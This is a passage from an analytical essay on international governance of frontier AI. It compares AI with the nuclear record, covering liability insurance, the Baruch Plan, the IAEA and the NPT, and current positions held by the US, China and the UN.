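This is the cap on what the industry owes. Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need more help beyond it. Three Mile Island cost about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, which the first layer easily covered. After Fukushima, TEPCO paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, about four times the American cap. If a similar accident happened in the United States, taxpayers or victims would have to bear the costs above the cap.

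The act made private nuclear power possible, because few companies would build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. It also makes operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar scheme for frontier developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, even if it had been careful, and the law would cap its liability. Every developer would have to buy insurance.

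The insurance matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average cost to society is $1 billion a year, but the developer can expect to lose only $50 million a year, because bankruptcy limits its losses. If it had to buy $200 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be at least $200 million a year. That is still less than the cost to society, but it is four times the cost the developer would otherwise consider.

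Trout also worries that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the danger. With insurance, even optimistic developers would pay a definite premium every year. Because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes, he expects them to investigate how one could happen, monitor developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Insurers normally avoid funding research that helps their competitors, but they would probably have to cover AI jointly, as they do nuclear power. In his later paper, Trout finds that nuclear insurers work hard to price the risk at each site.

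The same nuclear record suggests how hard this would be. Trout thinks that a cap far above about $200 billion would not make developers more careful, but private insurers cover a nuclear site for only about $500 million. If six developers had to share the rest, each would owe about $33 billion, perhaps just after a catastrophe had driven away their customers. The nuclear pool has many more contributors. Private insurers also have little financial reason to worry about the worst accidents, because their policies limit what they pay.

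Another problem is that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident and how much cover it needs (*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, 2026). Instruments can trace a radiation leak to a reactor, but a court would find it much harder to decide how much an AI model contributed to a cyberattack that people planned. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel for AI liability but accepts that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem less clear.

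If only the developer is liable, a bank that carelessly gave an AI agent control of its payments would not have to pay for the resulting catastrophe. Trout defends this rule by arguing that developers can prevent accidents most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous. This argument is weaker for models that anyone can download and alter, since the developer cannot supervise them.

Trout proposes insurance alongside regulation and expects governments to deal with risks that nobody can insure. Compulsory cover could start with smaller and clearer losses, such as damage from an AI agent's unauthorised hacking. An international version could add public money, as the Paris Convention on nuclear liability does. The Convention's three layers provide at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together,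 according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

### When the government has too much power

A government that controlled AI developers could use them to spy on its citizens or attack other countries, and a state-owned laboratory could hardly refuse or sue. In early 2026 Anthropic, a private company, refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it went to court after the department declared it a supply chain risk.

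Governments can also protect a favourite company that they don't own. Many German politicians were proud of Wirecard, a payments company that seemed able to compete with American technology firms. When the Financial Times reported signs of fraud in 2019, the German financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The government of a country with one leading AI developer might be just as reluctant to believe bad news about it. If the government owned the developer, it could also try to hide an accident, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl.

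Even a justified intervention can be hard to check. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) said that any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Some officials feared that China could steal the research. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

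In their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies mentioned no request and announced no pause. They said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They defended their work, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing the research would not stop adversaries.

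The NSA had good reasons to worry, and it may be the only federal agency with enough experts to test the strongest models for such abilities. VandeHei calls the government's approach smart, but also compares the NSA's checks on unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Outsiders can't tell whether it treated the companies equally or had a good reason each time.

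The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers the public can be useful to spies. An agency that breaks codes should therefore not decide alone which weaknesses to keep secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, and a month later other attackers used it to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

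Secret orders can still have limits. Under a 1951 law, the US government can forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention, but each order expires after a year unless officials renew it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and ask for compensation. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received such an order for an encryption device and protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. A law could similarly require any order to pause AI research to be in writing and have an expiry date, and could let the developer appeal to a judge with a security clearance.

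## Would governments agree to create such a body?

An international body requires rival governments to accept the same rules, whereas a single government can regulate its own developers through national law. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, governments took twelve years to set up the IAEA, and they succeeded only after giving up a far more ambitious plan.

### The Baruch Plan

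In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. Only the United States had the bomb. To work out its position, the American government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, with a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas in their report, which came out in March.

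The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail. If every country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess which of the many people doing legal work intended to make a bomb. The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the mines and run all the dangerous plants. Nobody else could lawfully enrich uranium, so any other enrichment plant would be proof of a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would not get far ahead of the rest.

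President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN on 14 June. Baruch added that violations would be punished swiftly and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and controls would come later. Under Baruch's version, the United States could have kept its bombs for years while foreigners examined Soviet mines and factories. Soviet leaders also expected America's allies to outvote them in the Authority, where they would have had no veto to block punishments. Stalin wanted his own bomb too, and already had a large programme to build one. At the end of December the UN commission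 backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have changed Stalin's mind, but governments negotiating over AI would probably also disagree about which step should come first. The leading country would want inspectors inside its rivals' data centres before it agreed to slow down, and the rivals would want it to slow down first.

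### Atoms for Peace

By late 1953 Britain had the bomb too, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested much more powerful thermonuclear devices. On 8 December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a new agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to the agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have to give up its weapons or hand over its mines.

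In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, accepts that Eisenhower's motives included sharing civilian technology and limiting the spread of weapons. But Röhrlich says Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military side, and shape the new world order.

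The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning nuclear weapons before anything else. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also raised the valid concern with the Americans that reactors around the world would produce plutonium that could be used in bombs. The United States started drafting a statute anyway with seven friendly countries, including Britain, France and Canada, and made clear that it would go ahead without Moscow. The Soviet Union joined the talks in 1955. Twelve countries, now including India and Brazil, agreed on a text in Washington in early 1956.

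In autumn 1956, 81 countries debated the draft Statute in New York. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, objected that inspections would fall on countries that needed help, while those with their own uranium and factories would escape them. He particularly disliked a clause that gave the agency control over plutonium made from the fuel it supplied. The compromise allowed countries to keep the plutonium they needed for their own reactors and research. The conference adopted the Statute unanimously in October, and it came into force in July 1957.

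The International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards were very limited. They first applied to three tonnes of uranium that Japan got through the agency in 1959. Its first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, about a thirtieth of the output of a large modern power reactor. The agency extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964. Röhrlich concludes that governments chose the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

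### The non-proliferation bargain

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals, but neither wanted many more countries to follow, and the Soviets especially feared a West German bomb. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

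The treaty is a bargain between two groups of countries. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. The others promised never to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

These terms are unequal. An inspector can check whether Japan has diverted plutonium, but it is hard to prove that the United States is negotiating in bad faith. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to sign. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their industries and expose trade secrets to competitors in countries without inspections. To reassure them, the United States offered to open its own civil plants to the IAEA.

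The bargain also spread the technology it was supposed to control. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on India's promise to use it peacefully. Even so, nearly every country eventually joined. Most had no plans to build a bomb, so they gave up little by promising not to, and they were safer if their neighbours made the same promise.

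An AI agreement could not simply copy this bargain, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty places its heaviest obligations on countries without nuclear weapons. A safety standard for frontier AI has to bind the countries that have the technology, above all the United States and China. If Kenya promised not to release an unsafe frontier model, it would give up almost nothing and make nobody much safer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a closer match because it places the same duties on every member with nuclear power plants, but it sets no penalties for breaking them.

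### What could an AI bargain offer?

Advanced chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer most countries, and it already trades access to them for checks. In November 2025 it allowed two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips if they met security and reporting requirements. These deals resemble the dozens of nuclear agreements that the United States signed with individual countries in the 1950s, which left the IAEA with little to supply. But in the 1960s the United States began handing over its inspections under those agreements to the IAEA. An AI body could similarly take over the checks in chip deals once it had the staff.

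Access to models is a weaker offer because many countries can already download capable models for free. A country that receives a frontier model's weights also keeps them if it later breaks the agreement, as India kept its Canadian reactor. Developers could instead give members early access through their own servers, since they can cut off that access later. Hospitals and power companies could then use a new model to find weaknesses in their computer systems before criminals got an equally capable one.

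Safety knowledge is easy to share but a poor bargaining tool, because withholding it from non-members would make members less safe too. If a developer found a reliable way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, for example, every country would be safer if all developers used it. An AI body should give such knowledge to everyone, and could start before governments agreed on anything else.

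Many governments also want a vote. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that most states have had little say in the AI technologies that will shape their future, Xinhua reported. The IAEA has a useful compromise, in which at least ten of the 35 seats on its Board go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology and other countries fill most of the rest by election. An AI body with a similar rule could guarantee the United States and China a seat each without giving either a veto.

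Many developing countries need computing power, trained people, and models that work in their languages. In February 2026 Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to help, an amount equal to about 16 days of Anthropic's recent revenue. Poorer countries might reasonably see safety as a concern of rich countries and ask for this kind of help in return for accepting inspections, as many of them did with nuclear technology.

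None of this gives the United States or China much reason to accept limits on itself. But each could gain early warning of accidents and some assurance that the other's developers must pass the same tests. Both would also suffer if terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, much as both superpowers in the 1960s would have suffered from a world with 20 or 30 nuclear-armed states. However, a government is unlikely to accept limits to reduce a danger it doesn't believe in.

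The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may be a better precedent than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first restricted the rich countries that made and used most of these chemicals. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay for these countries' switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The comparison's main weakness is that companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals, while nobody has a safe substitute for the most capable AI models.

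### Where governments stand

The United States has been the clearest opponent. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Trump took the same line a year later when he dismissed a "globalist scheme", and his White House Accord is purely voluntary. But his administration has made demands of developers at home, so it objects more to foreign authority than to control of AI in general.

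China presents itself as the champion of international cooperation. When Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation, which will be based in Shanghai. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Guterres attended the ceremony.

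China says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance, a purpose broad enough to cover anything from training courses to binding rules. The country with the most frontier developers is not a member. Röhrlich observes that countries that propose rules for a technology are also claiming leadership in it, and China's project fits that pattern as well as Eisenhower's did. Joining could still make sense for a developing country, because membership requires little of members and may bring access to Chinese technology.

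The UN has the widest membership and little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report. The panel can assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside its mandate. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country discuss the subject.

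Guterres wants these two bodies to lead to a firmer framework. In September he argued that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wants the framework within a year, with independent oversight and membership open to all countries (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

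Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to meet a deadline that no government is bound to respect. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) notes that major powers increasingly bypassed the UN during Guterres's ten years in charge. Countries could probably agree within a year on a text that repeats general principles, but agreeing on who may inspect an American or Chinese developer would take much longer.

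### Rafael Grossi's objection

Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told RIA Novosti that he thinks AI is too complex for anyone to govern worldwide, though he is optimistic about it in general. In the same interview, he said that he would use AI in office, but that the final decision must remain with a human.

Grossi sees a place for international agencies with particular jobs. In April he told the Council on Foreign Relations that international organisations work very well when they have a clear mandate agreed by their members and provide a service no country can provide alone. His examples were the UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications. He added that there was demand for more such bodies and mentioned AI, though he called it "a bigger debate than that". His objection therefore counts strongly against an agency for all AI, but much less against one that writes tests for biological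 risk or passes on incident reports.

Grossi's alternative is minimum guarantees from the leading companies, which he compares with Rosatom. But Rosatom belongs to a government that has signed treaties with the IAEA. A private American developer has no such duty, so its guarantees would be voluntary unless its own government enforced them. Grossi was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto any candidate. He may sincerely believe that nobody can manage AI in all three countries, but his candidacy also gave him a good reason not to offer to do it.

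He doubted that the Security Council could enforce an agreement. He recalled that until about 2017, its permanent members could agree on resolutions against Iran and North Korea despite their other quarrels. He said this consensus was gone and might not return for a long time, and he expected deals "case by case" instead.

### A shared sense of danger

Many critics think an IAEA for AI is premature because governments do not agree that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that treating the two as equal threats distorts the debate about regulation. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the harm nuclear weapons could do, but the worst harms predicted from AI have not happened, and officials disagree about those predictions. In September 2026, Guterres called runaway AI one of three existential threats to the world, just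 after Trump had played down the risk (*UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*, Otago Daily Times).

The nuclear record supports this objection less than it seems to. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when fear of the bomb was fresh. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and points out that several leading figures of the time believed they could not stop it. Countries joined the IAEA in 1957 partly because they wanted reactors. Other international bodies began without a disaster. Governments founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because messages had to cross borders, and its successor is one of the agencies Grossi praises.

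The critics are still right about the more powerful kinds of AI body. A government will join a body that shares test methods even if it thinks the danger is small, because membership requires little of it. But it won't let an international body delay its most important companies' products unless it is seriously worried. The UN panel could narrow the disagreement about the danger over time by giving every government the same account of the evidence, but the United States voted against the panel's appointment.

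An accident could change governments' minds faster, as Chernobyl did, though waiting for one would be a terrible strategy. Supporters of an AI body could draft rules for tests and incident reports now, while few governments are willing to make them binding, so that a text is ready if an accident happens. The IAEA had prepared in this way before Chernobyl by writing guidelines on notification.

### Are treaties too slow?

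The other common objection is that AI advances faster than governments can negotiate. The table applies the nuclear timetable to AI, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. That starting point is optimistic, because ChatGPT did not alarm governments the way Hiroshima did.

| Nuclear step | Year | Years after 1945 | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detailed plan for international control | 1946 | 1 | 2023 |
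| The IAEA's Statute comes into force | 1957 | 12 | 2034 |
| First rules for inspections | 1961 | 16 | 2038 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | 1970 | 25 | 2047 |

AI kept pace with the first step of the timetable, as OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency in May 2023. The rest of the timetable looks far too slow. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even if that took five times as long as the group expects, it would happen before 2034.

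Such forecasts have often been wrong, but delay would be a problem even if this one is too. The United States had more than 5,000 nuclear warheads by the time the IAEA opened. The agency could still be useful because most countries had no bomb and reactors took years to build. An AI body that opened in 2034 would have to deal with whatever developers had already released, including models that anyone could copy.

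Governments can move much faster than they did after 1945. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and it took effect that October. They had been discussing a ban since 1958, so they already knew one another's positions, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened their leaders. They also left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

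Slow negotiations matter less once a treaty exists, if its members can update the technical rules as easily as they do in shipping, but the first negotiation would take just as long.

### Starting with a few countries

Starting with a small group of countries would be quickest. Eight countries drafted the first version of the IAEA's Statute. After India's 1974 nuclear test, seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met quietly in London to agree on common conditions for their sales. That group is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 members. Only 24 countries and the European Community first signed the Montreal Protocol, but it banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every UN member eventually did.

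AI already has a possible starting point in the international network that government testing institutes from nine countries and the EU formed in November 2024. The United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya were among the founders, but China was not. The network has carried out joint tests of models, and its institutes could agree on one test for biological risk and accept one another's results without a treaty. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 could then write that test into their laws, so that developers would have to pass it to sell in their markets.

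If the group left out the United States, it could still influence American developers, because they want customers abroad, but it could do little about models that they use only at home. If it left out China, American officials would worry that their companies were following rules that Chinese competitors ignored, and China already has its own organisation that could write different rules. Two rival sets of standards would be better than none for the countries that used them, but neither would reassure the United States and China about each other.

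Washington and Beijing would therefore need at least a narrow agreement of their own. They reached one in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was a single sentence with no way to check compliance, and it didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted. A modest next step would be a promise to warn each other when an AI agent breaks into the other's computers. Each side could at least check the warnings against what it found on its own systems.

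Russia would matter less at first, since it has far less computing power. Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian researcher who thinks an AI counterpart of the IAEA is unlikely, told Lenta.ru that a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify. He may be right, since a ban would have to cover secret projects and countless users. But a first agreement among a few governments could be much easier to verify if it only required the largest developers to carry out a particular test.
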